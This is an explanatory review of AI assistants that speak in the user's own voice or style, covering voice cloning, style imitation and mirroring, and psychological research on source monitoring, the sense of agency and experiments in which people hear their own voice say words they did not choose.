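# AI assistants that speak in the user's own voice and style

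## What it means for an assistant to speak as its user

An AI assistant speaks as its user when its words, or the voice that delivers them, resemble the user's own. Suppose Ana's friend Tom has invited her to dinner on Saturday, and her knee is bad again. She tells her assistant, which is built on a large language model (software that generates text by predicting it piece by piece), to turn Tom down and suggest next week. The assistant drafts a reply that looks like Ana's other messages, with no greeting, two short sentences and a joke about the knee. Ana is cooking, so the assistant reads the draft aloud in a synthetic copy of her voice. She asks for a change or two, and by the end of the exchange the assistant's remarks to her are as short as hers and include her word "knackered".

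The assistant imitated Ana in three separate ways. It read the draft back in a voice clone, which is synthetic speech generated from a recording of a particular person and made to sound like them. The draft itself was style imitation, which is text generated to read as if a particular person had written it. The drift towards "knackered" was mirroring, in which an assistant shifts its own wording, tone or accent towards the user's during a conversation. Any of these can occur without the others. A cloned voice can read out a weather report in prose that Ana would never write, and an imitation of her emails can stay on the screen as text. Mirroring also differs from style imitation because an assistant that mirrors Ana is still talking as itself, and nobody would take its "knackered" for hers.

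### Speaking to the user and speaking for the user

Whether an assistant speaks for its user or to its user depends on the audience. If Ana's assistant drafts a message to Tom and reads it aloud to her, it speaks for Ana in the draft, because the draft is meant for Tom, and to Ana when it reads the draft aloud.

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one individual's data to simulate what that individual would do in new situations. The paper distinguishes four roles. The target is the person imitated, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it and the interactor deals with it. When the assistant writes to Tom as Ana, Ana is the target and operator, and Tom is the interactor. When it talks to Ana in her own voice, she is the target, operator and interactor.

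Ana agreed to be imitated, whereas most public worry about imitation concerns people who did not, as with deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or videos of real people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that when the person imitated also operates the model, privacy and consent become less of a concern, while disclosure and value become more of one. Disclosure concerns whether Tom should know that a model wrote the message. Value concerns whether a thank-you note carries the same gratitude if its sender spent no effort on it. Both issues require a recipient other than Ana. If she is the only audience, the question is how it affects her to hear or read words she did not choose as if they were her own.

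Examples exist for nearly every pairing of imitation and use. *InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for emotional support that speaks to the user in a clone of their own voice. The software classifies the emotion in the user's speech and selects a strategy for the conversation, and then OpenAI's language model GPT-4 writes the reply. For cloned voices that address other people, *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who have lost their speech and speakers whose recordings are dubbed into another language by a studio.

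An assistant can act for someone without imitating them. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can phone for a subscriber to make reservations or wait on hold, and a restaurant will presumably take a booking from any voice it can understand.

An assistant can use the user's phrasing when addressing the user or when addressing other people. When it addresses the user, this is mirroring in everyday chat, which *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) looks for in transcripts of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Google Messages, a texting app, may provide an example of addressing other people. According to *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies* (Schenck, 2026), unfinished code in the app points to suggested replies that draw on the chat to match its tone, though Google may never release the feature.

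The most familiar pairing is written style addressed to others. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Google could make it easier to use Gmail's 'Help Me Write' feature* that "Help Me Write" already adapts its drafts to the way a person normally writes. Almost no assistants write to users in the users' own style, perhaps because few people want messages from themselves. The closest example is again InnerSelf, which can reword a user's complaint as encouragement in the first person, changing "I'll NEVER be good at this" to "I CAN get better at this". The reply keeps some of the user's wording, but the encouragement follows a script, and the pronoun "I" probably does more than any similarity of style to make it sound like the user.

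The two uses overlap in practice. Ana reads or hears each draft before Tom does, so an assistant that speaks for her usually speaks to her first. Tom is the sole audience only when the assistant sends replies automatically, a use that McIlroy-Young and colleagues also consider.

### From a recording to a voice

In voice cloning, a person or program supplies text, and software speaks it in a chosen voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) contrasts this with voice conversion, in which one person speaks and software changes the recording so that another person seems to be speaking.

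*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early Google system made of three neural networks, each trained separately.

The speaker encoder was trained to tell whether two clips come from the same person, using 36 million short utterances from 18,000 speakers, without transcripts. For each clip, the network outputs a list of 256 numbers. Training adjusts the network until lists from the same speaker, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction and lists from different speakers point in different directions. The list therefore captures what stays constant in a voice while the words change. To describe a new speaker, the system cuts the recording into 0.8-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, computes a list for each window and averages them. The result is the same size however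 long the recording is. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a newer multilingual system, also turns a recording of any length into a description of fixed size.

The synthesizer then converts the sentence into a sequence of speech sounds and uses these to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. It uses the speaker description at every step, so the same sentence produces different spectrograms for Ana and Tom. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. The networks stay the same for each new speaker. A few seconds of Ana talking about anything are enough to compute her description, and the system can then say sentences in her voice that she has never spoken.

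Newer systems need less recorded speech and respond faster. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech and start speaking about a tenth of a second after a request, which is quick enough for live conversation. The model can work from a speaker description, as above, but Sun and colleagues caution that these descriptions capture emotion and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, only weakly. The model can also take a recording with its transcript and continue in the same manner with new text, which preserves prosody better.

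Ana's recording supplies only the sound of the assistant's speech. The language model generates the sentences, and the cloning software will speak a refusal, an apology or a political opinion equally well in her voice.

### Written style

The simplest way to imitate someone's writing is to paste in samples. The user, or an assistant with access to old mail, puts a few earlier messages into the prompt (the text the model receives before it generates anything) and adds what the new message should convey. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) focuses on this method as the most accessible in practice, and has the model infer the style from the samples without a description. The test in *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used five blog posts by the same author and also instructed the model to match the author's tone, vocabulary and sentence structure.

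A stored profile replaces the samples with a description of the user's style. In another arm of the test, Sawant had a model summarize an author's formality, vocabulary, rhetorical devices and other traits from up to ten posts. The generating model then received the summary but none of the posts. An assistant can keep such a profile and reuse it for every later message. However, a profile might record that Ana writes short, dry sentences and still give little idea of how she would joke about her knee.

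*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) uses both writing samples and a style profile. The profile covers 28 aspects of style, and for each one the model records a pattern it has found, quotations as evidence, and habits to avoid. The model writes a draft from the samples, then revises it twice against the profile. Each time, it scores the revision on five criteria and improves the text on the one with the lowest score.

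In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on one person's writing, which changes its internal parameters. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes this as adapting the model separately for each author. When a model works from samples or a profile, the style lasts only while that text is in the prompt. A fine-tuned model keeps the style permanently, but this takes more computing and requires maintaining an adapted version for every user. *Catch Me If You Can?* describes such methods as often impractical when time is short.

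Whichever method an assistant uses, old messages determine only how the new one should sound. Ana's instruction supplied part of the content, which was to turn Tom down and suggest next week. The model made up the joke. The shorter the instruction, the more of the content the model makes up, and it writes all of it in her style.

The instruction also shows the user's style. Sawant's test used neutral summaries of each post as prompts, because an author's own opening sentence would also have given the model that author's vocabulary and punctuation. Ordinary users don't take this precaution, so if Ana types "cant do sat, knees gone again", she has already given the assistant a sample of her writing.

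### Mirroring without a feature

The same mechanism explains mirroring. A language model generates text by continuing what came before, which in a conversation includes everything the user has written. Mirroring therefore doesn't require a dedicated feature, although developers can also instruct an assistant to match its user's tone. To study mirroring, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave models part of an existing dialogue and asked them only to continue it. They suggest that a model's initial training, which rewards a close fit to the preceding text, is the likely source of some of the mirroring.

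People similarly adapt their language to the person they are talking with. Linguists call this accommodation and regard it as largely unconscious. Much of the research involves counting function words such as pronouns, articles and negations, because speakers use them constantly and seldom notice which ones they choose.

Language style matching (LSM) scores how similarly two parties use such words, from 0 to 1. If a is the share of a given class of words in one person's text and b the share in the other's, the score for that class is

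LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

Suppose that articles make up 8 per cent of Ana's words and 6 per cent of the assistant's. The score is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Swapping the two parties leaves it unchanged, so a high score cannot show who moved towards whom. Blevins wanted to know exactly that and used a directional measure:

P(the reply has the feature, given that the message before it has it) − P(the reply has the feature).

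If an assistant uses a negation in 40 per cent of all its replies, but in 60 per cent of its replies to messages that contain one, it scores 0.2 for negation. A score of zero would mean that the user's wording made no difference. (Both sets of figures are invented for illustration.)

Cloning requires a recording of the user, and deliberate style imitation requires samples, so an assistant could ask permission when it collects them. Mirroring requires neither, so it has no similar point at which the assistant would ask.

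### Trust, reliance, agency, ownership, autonomy

In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between several effects the assistant might have on Ana, including trust and reliance. Trust is a stated or felt willingness to depend on a source, while reliance is acting on what the source says. Zhou and colleagues asked listeners to rate on a five-point scale whether they would trust instructions or answers from a voice, but left tests with tasks that require actual reliance to future work. Either can occur without the other. Ana may say that she trusts her assistant and still check the date in every draft. On a busy evening, she may send a draft unread even though she thinks the assistant is careless. Tom's trust is in Ana, because he believes the message on the assumption that it is hers, and he may have no opinion of the software.

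The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action or utterance. The sense of ownership is the feeling that a text or idea is one's own, whoever produced it. Because Ana pressed "send", she may fully feel that she turned Tom down, while the joke about the knee feels like somebody else's. If the assistant had replied while she slept, she would not feel that she had done anything, but the next morning she might recognise every phrase as hers.

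Autonomy here means forming beliefs and choices by processes that one controls and would endorse on reflection. Because autonomy is not a feeling, asking Ana cannot settle whether she has it. Suppose she had not made up her mind about Saturday and asked only for "a reply to Tom". The assistant drafts a refusal that sounds like her, and she sends it. She may feel that she decided and that the words are her own. She might still stand by the refusal if she learned that it came from a pattern in her old messages, in which case little is lost, but she might not.

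The opposite case is also possible. Someone who hates writing thank-you notes might knowingly hand the job to an assistant, check the result and send a note that does not feel like theirs. Their autonomy is intact even though their sense of ownership is weak. Similarly, a change in people's opinions during an experiment does not by itself show a loss of autonomy, because people also change their minds for reasons they would gladly defend.

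## Theories of how people tell their own words from someone else's

A week after turning Tom down, Ana remembers the joke about her knee but isn't sure whether she or the assistant thought of it. Psychologists call judging where a memory, an idea or a sentence came from "source monitoring". *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the leading account of it. Other theories concern Ana's immediate reactions, such as whether she feels that she is the one speaking and whether she warms to a conversation partner who talks like her.

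### Memories carry no label

Under the source monitoring framework, a memory has no label that records its origin, so people have to infer the origin from whatever else comes to mind with it. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) sorts these clues into four kinds: where and when something happened, how it looked or sounded, what it meant and how it felt, and the mental work that went into it. Memories of things people have perceived tend to contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of their own thoughts tend to contain more traces of mental work. When Ana wonders whether she or her assistant came up with a joke, she will probably credit herself if she recalls trying out two other jokes first, and the assistant if she recalls the line appearing on her phone.

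These are only tendencies. As Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell point out in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People also make many source judgements quickly and without deliberation. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, give the example of recalling a remark in a particular person's voice and attributing it to that person. This shortcut is usually sound, but it would mislead Ana if an assistant had made the remark in her voice. She could catch the mistake by reasoning more slowly, for instance by remembering that she was cooking at the time and could not have typed anything. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people usually reason this way when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors if their attention was divided, they have little time to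 decide, or the possible sources resemble each other.

*The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988) tested whether people confuse heard and imagined words more when the voices are alike. In the first experiment, 24 students listened to a woman say some words and imagined others in their own voice, the woman's voice or a different person's voice, with a separate group for each. They took a surprise memory test a few minutes later. Among the words they recognised, they correctly separated heard from imagined 89 per cent of the time if they had imagined their own voice, 78 per cent for the different person's voice and 62 per cent for the speaker's. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Each group had only seven to nine students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a second experiment with 15 women and a taped voice also found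 higher accuracy for their own voice (75 per cent) than for the speaker's (64 per cent). The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that memories carry labels such as "heard" or "imagined", because such labels would be equally easy to read whichever voice a student had imagined.

The additional errors went in one direction. Students attributed to the speaker about half of the words they had imagined in her voice and later recognised, but they seldom claimed to have imagined a word she had said. If the same were true of Ana, imitation would lead her to attribute her own words to the clone, whereas the worry is that people adopt a machine's ideas as their own. But her situation is different because the students made their own thoughts sound like someone else, while the clone makes someone else's sentences sound like Ana.

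Garrison and colleagues found a similar tendency to attribute words to outside sources. They gave 45 people familiar phrases such as "Bacon and Eggs", sometimes leaving out the last word for the participants to supply, and later asked which words they had supplied. People were more likely to mistake a word they had supplied for one they had been given than the reverse. They also made more mistakes with phrases they had heard than with phrases they had read, and fewer mistakes when they had spoken the phrases aloud. Ana may therefore find it harder to remember which words were hers in drafts she listens to silently than in drafts she reads on a screen.

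One explanation for the tendency to credit others is that people expect to remember making something up, so they attribute a memory with no trace of effort to someone else. By this rule, Ana would not claim the assistant's joke, provided her own jokes take effort. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) argued that people can more easily recognise a mental image as their own if forming it took effort. An assistant that finishes Ana's sentences makes writing easier for her, so her own half of the text may leave as little trace of effort in her memory as the assistant's half.

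Shared documents remove other clues. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) points out that writing tools insert suggestions directly into the user's text, where the user can accept or overwrite them at each keystroke, and that the result looks uniform. If Ana and the assistant write a document together in one evening, she can't tell their words apart by how they look or by when and where they were written. She has to rely on the style and her memory of the effort, or on that memory alone if the assistant also imitates her style.

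### Familiarity and ease

People who recall neither the effort nor the setting can rely on vaguer impressions, such as how familiar a sentence feels or how fluently (quickly and easily) they process it. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) reviews experiments in which fluency affected answers about sources. In one, participants heard some words and saw others. They were then tested on these words and new ones, each shown briefly. When they managed to identify a word, they were more likely to say they had seen it earlier, even if they had heard it or it was new.

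Ana presumably takes in sentences in her own style easily, because they use her vocabulary and rhythm. If she treats that ease as a sign that she wrote them, she will mistake an imitation for her own writing even if she doesn't remember writing it. Such ease, or fluency, is a reasonable clue in general. Huang and Shanks found in their experiments that participants identified words faster when they also remembered the source correctly. An assistant that imitates Ana's style would make the clue less reliable, because she would find its sentences easy too.

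Ana's confidence may not help her much either. Sanders and Cowell (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, found that a strong memory of an item makes people surer of where it came from without making them more accurate. Ana could be certain the joke was hers simply because she remembers it so well.

### How much difference could imitation make?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, allows a rough calculation. Suppose that each sentence Ana remembers brings with it some amount of evidence that it is hers, and that all the clues combine into one number. Her own sentences average 2 on this scale and the assistant's average 0. Both vary around their averages in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Ana claims every sentence whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. If she and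 the assistant wrote equally many sentences, she makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion midway between the averages, at 1. (All the numbers are invented for illustration.)

If d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and the criterion lies midway, the share of the assistant's sentences that Ana takes for her own is

share = 1 − Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. With d = 2, the share is 1 − Φ(1), or about 16 per cent. Now suppose that the assistant imitates her style, which raises the average for its sentences to 1 and halves the distance. If Ana moves her criterion to the new midpoint, the share is 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31 per cent.

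She might not move it there. If she doesn't know about the imitation, she may keep the old criterion, and if she becomes suspicious, she may adopt a much stricter one:

| Situation | Criterion | Assistant's sentences that Ana claims | Ana's sentences that she credits to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Imitation, criterion at the new midpoint | 1.5 | 31% | 31% |
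| Imitation, criterion unchanged | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Imitation, strict criterion | 2 | 16% | 50% |

Under the strict criterion, people attribute their own words to someone else, as the students did in 1988. Telling Ana that the assistant imitates her could therefore change which mistake she makes more often, but it would do little to reduce the total. To make fewer mistakes, she needs better evidence, such as a provenance record, which is a stored history of which parts of a text came from her and which from the assistant.

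The example assumes that resemblance brings the two distributions closer together, and not all researchers accept this. In *Source Memory for Mental Imagery*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Ellis and Oswald (2015) showed 234 students whole and half pictures of symmetrical birds, butterflies, insects and leaves, and asked some of the students to complete the halves in their minds. Students were more likely to confuse whole and half pictures that were easy to imagine. The researchers then fitted a model that separates remembering how a picture had appeared from guessing after forgetting. Ease of imagining affected the guesses, but they found no evidence that it weakened memory of how a picture had appeared.

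If imitation works the same way, Ana still remembers writing just as many of her sentences, and the imitation misleads her only about sentences whose origin she has forgotten. A warning that affects how she guesses would then be more useful than the example implies. However, in this model memory for a source is either present or absent, whereas in signal detection models it is a matter of degree. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of model is unsettled. Their estimates of source memory were also very uncertain in one of the two experiments.

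### Who is speaking?

The sense of agency arises at the time of an action or utterance, but it is probably related to how well people later remember whether they imagined or perceived something. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people who were better at recognising their own actions as they happened were also better at remembering this difference.

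Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes comparator theories, which explain the sense of agency by a check that the brain makes on each action. When Ana says "knackered", her brain sends commands to her mouth and throat, and it uses a copy of those commands to predict what she will feel and hear. It then compares the prediction with what she feels and hears. If they match, she feels that she spoke. If they don't, the sound seems to come from somewhere else.

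Inferential theories hold that people infer whether they caused an action because they cannot observe the processes that produce it. In the best known, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, people judge whether they caused something much as they would judge whether someone else did. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* lists Wegner's three conditions for a sense of agency: the thought comes before the action, fits it, and is its only plausible cause. In one of Wegner's experiments, participants felt some control over another person's arm movements after receiving cues that matched those movements.

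Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, apply this approach to speech. Comparator theories assume that speakers know what they mean before they begin and need to hear themselves only to catch slips. Lind and colleagues propose that people often start with a vague plan and listen to themselves partly to find out what they have said. The two views differ most when someone says one word but hears their own voice say another, a situation Lind and colleagues have created in the laboratory. Comparator theories predict that the speaker will notice the substituted word and attribute it to an outside source. The inferential view predicts that the speaker may accept the word, and even believe they made a slip, if they could plausibly have said it.

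Ana, however, is usually silent while the assistant talks in her voice. Her brain has sent no commands to speak and so has no prediction to compare with the sound. On a comparator theory, even a perfect clone should therefore feel like a recording of someone else's speech. It might feel like her own speech if she spoke along with it. Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) found in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own* that people take even a stranger's voice for a modified version of their own if it accompanies their speech.

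On Wegner's theory, whether Ana feels that the words are hers depends on what she was thinking beforehand and how visible the assistant is. She intended to turn Tom down before the assistant wrote the draft, so she should feel some agency over the refusal. She should feel less over the joke, which she hadn't thought of beforehand. She also knows that the assistant wrote the draft, which gives her another plausible cause for all of it. That knowledge would be less prominent if the assistant only suggested a phrase while she was typing. Her own voice would be a further clue that she was the cause, though a weak one if she had just asked software to speak.

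*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different comparison, between the outcome and the person's goal. In two experiments with 16 participants each, people moved a pen towards a target on a screen without seeing their hand or the cursor. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes gave false feedback after a near miss or a hit close to the edge. Participants then rated how responsible they felt for the colour. They felt responsible when the target turned green, whether or not they had hit it. If agency depended on predicting the result of a movement, they should have felt responsible whenever the feedback was true, including after a real miss. The paper also cites research in which typists took credit when a computer secretly corrected their typos and took the blame when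 it secretly inserted some.

On this account, Ana should feel that she turned Tom down whenever the message does what she wanted, whether or not it uses her voice or style. A refusal colder than she intended would feel like someone else's even if it imitated her perfectly. The account is harder to apply to the joke because a message, unlike a target on a screen with one right colour, has many qualities that the sender never had in mind as goals.

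Moore favours a compromise called cue integration, in which people combine internal and external cues and give more weight to the reliable ones. When Ana types an instruction, her brain can predict the feel of the keys but not the sentences that come back. External cues, including the sound of the voice, should therefore matter more than in ordinary speech. Moore also distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, which people reach by considering what they know. The clone could sound like someone else to Ana, and she could still judge that she turned Tom down, since she gave the instruction. Asking participants "Who said that?" measures the judgement and may miss the feeling.

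### Why copying might please or annoy

Even if Ana never mistakes the assistant for herself, its resemblance to her may affect how much she likes and trusts it. According to communication accommodation theory, developed by the social psychologist Howard Giles, speakers converge on a partner's way of talking to win approval or make themselves understood, and diverge from it to mark distance. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, summarize research in which pairs of people with higher language style matching had more rapport and more stable relationships. Chatbot designers have often assumed that matching a user's style would bring similar benefits. But the research on pairs is largely correlational, and people may match each other's style because they already get on. An assistant can also mirror Ana's style through text prediction alone, so the mirroring would please her as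 a sign of goodwill only if she took it for one.

Similarity-attraction theory, which the psychologist Donn Byrne developed from the 1960s, rests on the simpler premise that people like those who resemble them. The resemblance doesn't have to be new, so a cloned voice or matching style should help from the first sentence, whereas accommodation theory is about changes during the conversation. The theory applies to Ana's assistant only if liking leads to trust and a copy of oneself has the same appeal as a different person with similar views or habits.

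Expectancy violation theory, developed by the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, suggests why copying a user's style can backfire. People expect a conversation partner to behave in certain ways and reassess the partner when it doesn't. A surprise can be welcome, but Brandt and Wang see two risks for chatbots. Users may notice the style changing without realising that it follows their own, and so think the changes are random. And if the style changes at every turn, the chatbot may seem to lack a stable character, however well it matches the user on average. If Ana writes one stiff message about her tax return and then one in slang about Tom, an assistant that follows her both times will sound like two different people. A voice clone avoids this problem because it stays the same, but it can still surprise users, since few people expect their phone to answer them in their own voice.

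To separate these theories, an experiment would need to compare an assistant that matches the user's style from the start, one that adapts to it over time, and one that keeps its own style. A high language style matching (LSM) score alone would not distinguish the three.

### Predictions

Theories of agency disagree most about a voice clone that says something the user wanted said while the user is silent. The user should feel no agency if the feeling depends on sending commands to the mouth, some if it depends on judging the most likely cause of the speech, and a great deal if it depends on whether the speech served the user's goal. Theories of trust disagree about a user who unexpectedly hears their own voice, with similarity-attraction predicting more trust and expectancy violation predicting less.

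The theories also differ over timing. Liking should affect people during the conversation, while source confusion should grow later, as they forget details. That confusion could change opinions, because people who forget that a claim came from a source they distrusted may stop discounting it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Lind and colleagues suggest that opinions could also change because people infer their own attitudes as well as their own speech. If Ana accepts a sentence as hers, she may conclude that she believes it.

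Most of these theories predate talking assistants, so many entries below extend them to cases their originators did not discuss. A dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Theory | Trust | Agency | Memory | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | — | — | Closer imitation causes more confusion, in either direction; effort by the user reduces it | Influence grows once the user forgets the source |
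| Comparator | — | A clone feels foreign unless the user is speaking the same words | Words the user only heard lack traces of speaking | — |
| Inferential | — | Stronger if the words fit an earlier thought and the assistant is inconspicuous | The user claims words that they could plausibly have said | The user adopts views that they believe they expressed |
| Goal-matching | — | Strong whenever the result is what the user wanted, in any voice or style | — | — |
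| Accommodation | Rises as the assistant moves towards the user, if this seems friendly | — | — | — |
| Similarity-attraction | Higher from the first sentence | — | — | More persuasion, through liking |
| Expectancy violation | Falls if the copying is unwelcome or makes the assistant seem inconsistent | — | — | Less persuasion, if trust falls |

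## Experiments in which people hear their own voice say words they did not choose

The inferential view of speech predicts that people who hear their own voice say the wrong word will sometimes believe they said it. Lind and colleagues tested this with real-time speech exchange, in which a person says one word while hearing a recording of themselves saying another.

### Saying "green" and hearing "grey"

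Seventy-eight Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which the names of colours appear on a screen in coloured letters. The task is to name the colour of the letters and ignore what they spell. Participants wore sound-blocking ear muffs fitted with a microphone and loudspeakers. These relayed their speech with a delay of only 8 milliseconds, and loudly enough to mask any direct sound of it. An exchange took three steps:

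1. On an ordinary trial, the participant says "grå" (grey), and the researchers record it from a hidden control room. Software trims the recording so that it begins exactly where the word does.
2. Later in the test, the word "grey" appears in green letters, and the participant correctly says "grön" (green). As they start to speak, the software mutes the live sound and plays the recorded "grå".
3. The test stops, and the screen shows the question "What did you say?"

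The researchers attempted four exchanges per participant in a test of 250 trials. The question also appeared after four trials without an exchange, and participants correctly reported what they had said in 99.4 per cent of those cases.

When the recorded word began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken one, participants noticed 32 per cent of the substitutions and were certain about no more than 4 per cent. With poorer timing, they noticed 55.5 per cent and were certain about 24 per cent.

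Participants who noticed nothing might simply not have been listening. Their answers to the question are better evidence that many of them took the recorded word for their own:

| Reaction to an exchange the participant did not notice | Share |
|---|---|
| Answered with the word they had heard | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, for example by saying "no, green" | 16.5% |
| Answered with the word they had said, but later told an interviewer that they thought they had made a mistake | 29.7% |
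| Answered with the word they had said, and gave no clear sign of what they had experienced | about 15% |

Lind and colleagues add up the first three rows and conclude that participants believed they had said the recorded word in 85 per cent of these cases. The third row is weaker evidence because it depends on what people remembered in an interview after the test. But in the first two rows, which account for 55 per cent of the cases, participants reacted on the spot as if they had said the word.

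These figures are for people who suspected nothing. Once a participant noticed an exchange, the researchers discarded that person's later exchanges, because anyone on the alert could check each word against the colour on the screen. People who are looking for a substitution can evidently catch it very quickly. In a later experiment, the researchers warned people who were reading aloud that they would sometimes hear the wrong word, and told them to stop speaking as soon as it happened. In the preliminary results, slightly more than half of the interruptions came within 350 milliseconds.

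The words also made the swap easy to accept. "Grå" and "grön" begin with the same sounds, and both were possible answers, since one was the colour and the other was the word on the screen. Lind and colleagues expect people to reject a word that makes no sense in context, and doubt that anyone would accept "lion" in place of "rhinoceros". They also argue that people might be easier to fool in conversation, where many words would be plausible, than in a test where they almost never make mistakes. That is possible, but people in conversation usually have something they want to say, while a participant naming colours only wants to follow the instructions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether hearing the wrong word would change someone's idea of what they had meant.

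### Someone else's voice, or another mood

Zheng and colleagues changed the speaker instead of the word. They recruited 93 women and analysed the results of 62, who said either "day" or "too" on each of 155 trials while wearing headphones. For the first 20 trials, the women heard themselves. After that, they heard a stranger say the same word at the same moment. On a seven-point scale, they agreed that the voice felt like a modified version of their own, but generally not that it felt like their own voice.

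For the next five trials, the stranger said "page" or "test" while the women were still saying "day" or "too". The women's agreement that the voice was a modified version of their own fell well below the midpoint of the scale. After the words matched again, agreement gradually returned to about neutral among women who had many trials left.

Mismatched words therefore broke the illusion in Zheng's task, whereas most of Lind's participants accepted them. The most likely reason is that nobody doing Zheng's task could have said "page" by mistake, while "grey" was an easy mistake for someone looking at the word "grey". But Lind's participants, unlike Zheng's, heard their own voices, which may also have made them more willing to accept the wrong word.

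Most of the women also shifted their pitch towards the stranger's. For example, 22 of the 32 who heard the higher-voiced of two strangers did so when saying "day". The shift continued after the mismatch had broken the illusion, so a voice can evidently influence people's speech even when they no longer feel that it is theirs.

In a third experiment, Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues (2016) kept the speaker and the words the same and altered only the emotion. Participants read a short text aloud while software made their voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid. *DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes how the software works. Its standard happy setting raises the pitch by half a semitone, brightens the tone and adds a quick swoop in pitch at the start of each utterance. The sad setting lowers the pitch slightly and darkens the tone, and the fearful one makes the voice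 tremble. The software makes these changes in less than 20 milliseconds, so the speaker can carry on normally. The great majority of participants did not notice the change, and their ratings of their own mood moved in the same direction as the voice.

These participants apparently used the sound of their own speech as a cue to how they felt, much as Lind's participants used it as a cue to what they had said. In a related experiment, described in *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*, Fang, Chua and colleagues (2024) report that people felt less anxious during relationship conflicts if they heard a calmer version of their own voice. Of the findings on altered speech, those on emotion may matter most for assistants, because cloning software can give any sentence an emotional tone, although here too the participants were talking themselves,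 rather than hearing an assistant talk in their voice.

### Listening without speaking

In all of these experiments, people heard the altered voice while moving their own lips, whereas Ana's assistant talks while she is silent. That difference could be decisive, since in the speech exchange a timing error of even a few dozen milliseconds made people much more likely to notice the swap.

To check that the women could tell the stranger's voice from their own, Zheng and colleagues tested a separate group of ten after a pilot version of the experiment. On each of 20 trials, the participants listened to the same word twice, once in their own voice and once in the stranger's, and picked out their own. All ten were right every time. The women could mistake the stranger's voice for a modified version of their own only while they were speaking along with it.

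The voice in that check belonged to someone else, whereas a clone is supposed to sound like the listener. Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceMorph*, investigated how much of another person's voice they could mix into a clone before people stopped recognising themselves. Twenty-one people read two sentences aloud, and a commercial cloning system turned each recording into a speaker description, here a list of 192 numbers. The researchers paired each participant with a stranger of the same gender, similar age and similar accent. If A is the participant's description and B the stranger's, the description of the mixed voice is

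C = (1 − α)A + αB,

where α is the stranger's share. At α = 0 the system speaks in a plain clone of the participant, and at α = 1 in a clone of the stranger. Participants heard mixtures in steps of one per cent, in random order and interspersed with real recordings of themselves and of strangers. They rated from 1 to 7 how much each clip sounded like their own voice.

The average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 when the stranger's share reached 35.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 31.4 to 38.1), which Shimizu and colleagues treat as the threshold of self-recognition. But the plain clone was already close to the midpoint, scoring 4.36 compared with 6.74 for a real recording. Cloning alone therefore lowered the rating by more than two points, and mixing in about a third of a stranger's voice lowered it by less than half a point more.

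The clones' poor quality may partly explain their low ratings. Software that estimates how natural speech sounds gave the plain clones about 2 out of 5, and the synthetic voices spoke the sentences in roughly 8 seconds, while the participants had taken 10. People often dislike recordings of themselves, which lack the sound that normally reaches the ear through the skull, and Dai and colleagues recommend bone-conduction headphones for this reason. But the missing sound can't explain the clones' low ratings, because the participants easily recognised real recordings.

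Older participants tolerated more mixing, by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age. This result comes from only 17 people and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), so it is weak evidence that older people are easier to fool.

VoiceMorph concerns whether a voice sounds like the listener's. It doesn't measure the sense of agency, and someone can recognise their own voice on an answering machine without feeling that they are speaking.

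### Encouragement in one's own voice

Most developers of clones that speak to the user hope that advice or encouragement will be more effective if it seems to come from the user. They aren't trying to make people mistake the clone's speech for their own. Testing whether the user's own voice is more effective requires comparing it with a different voice saying the same words, and few of the studies do this.

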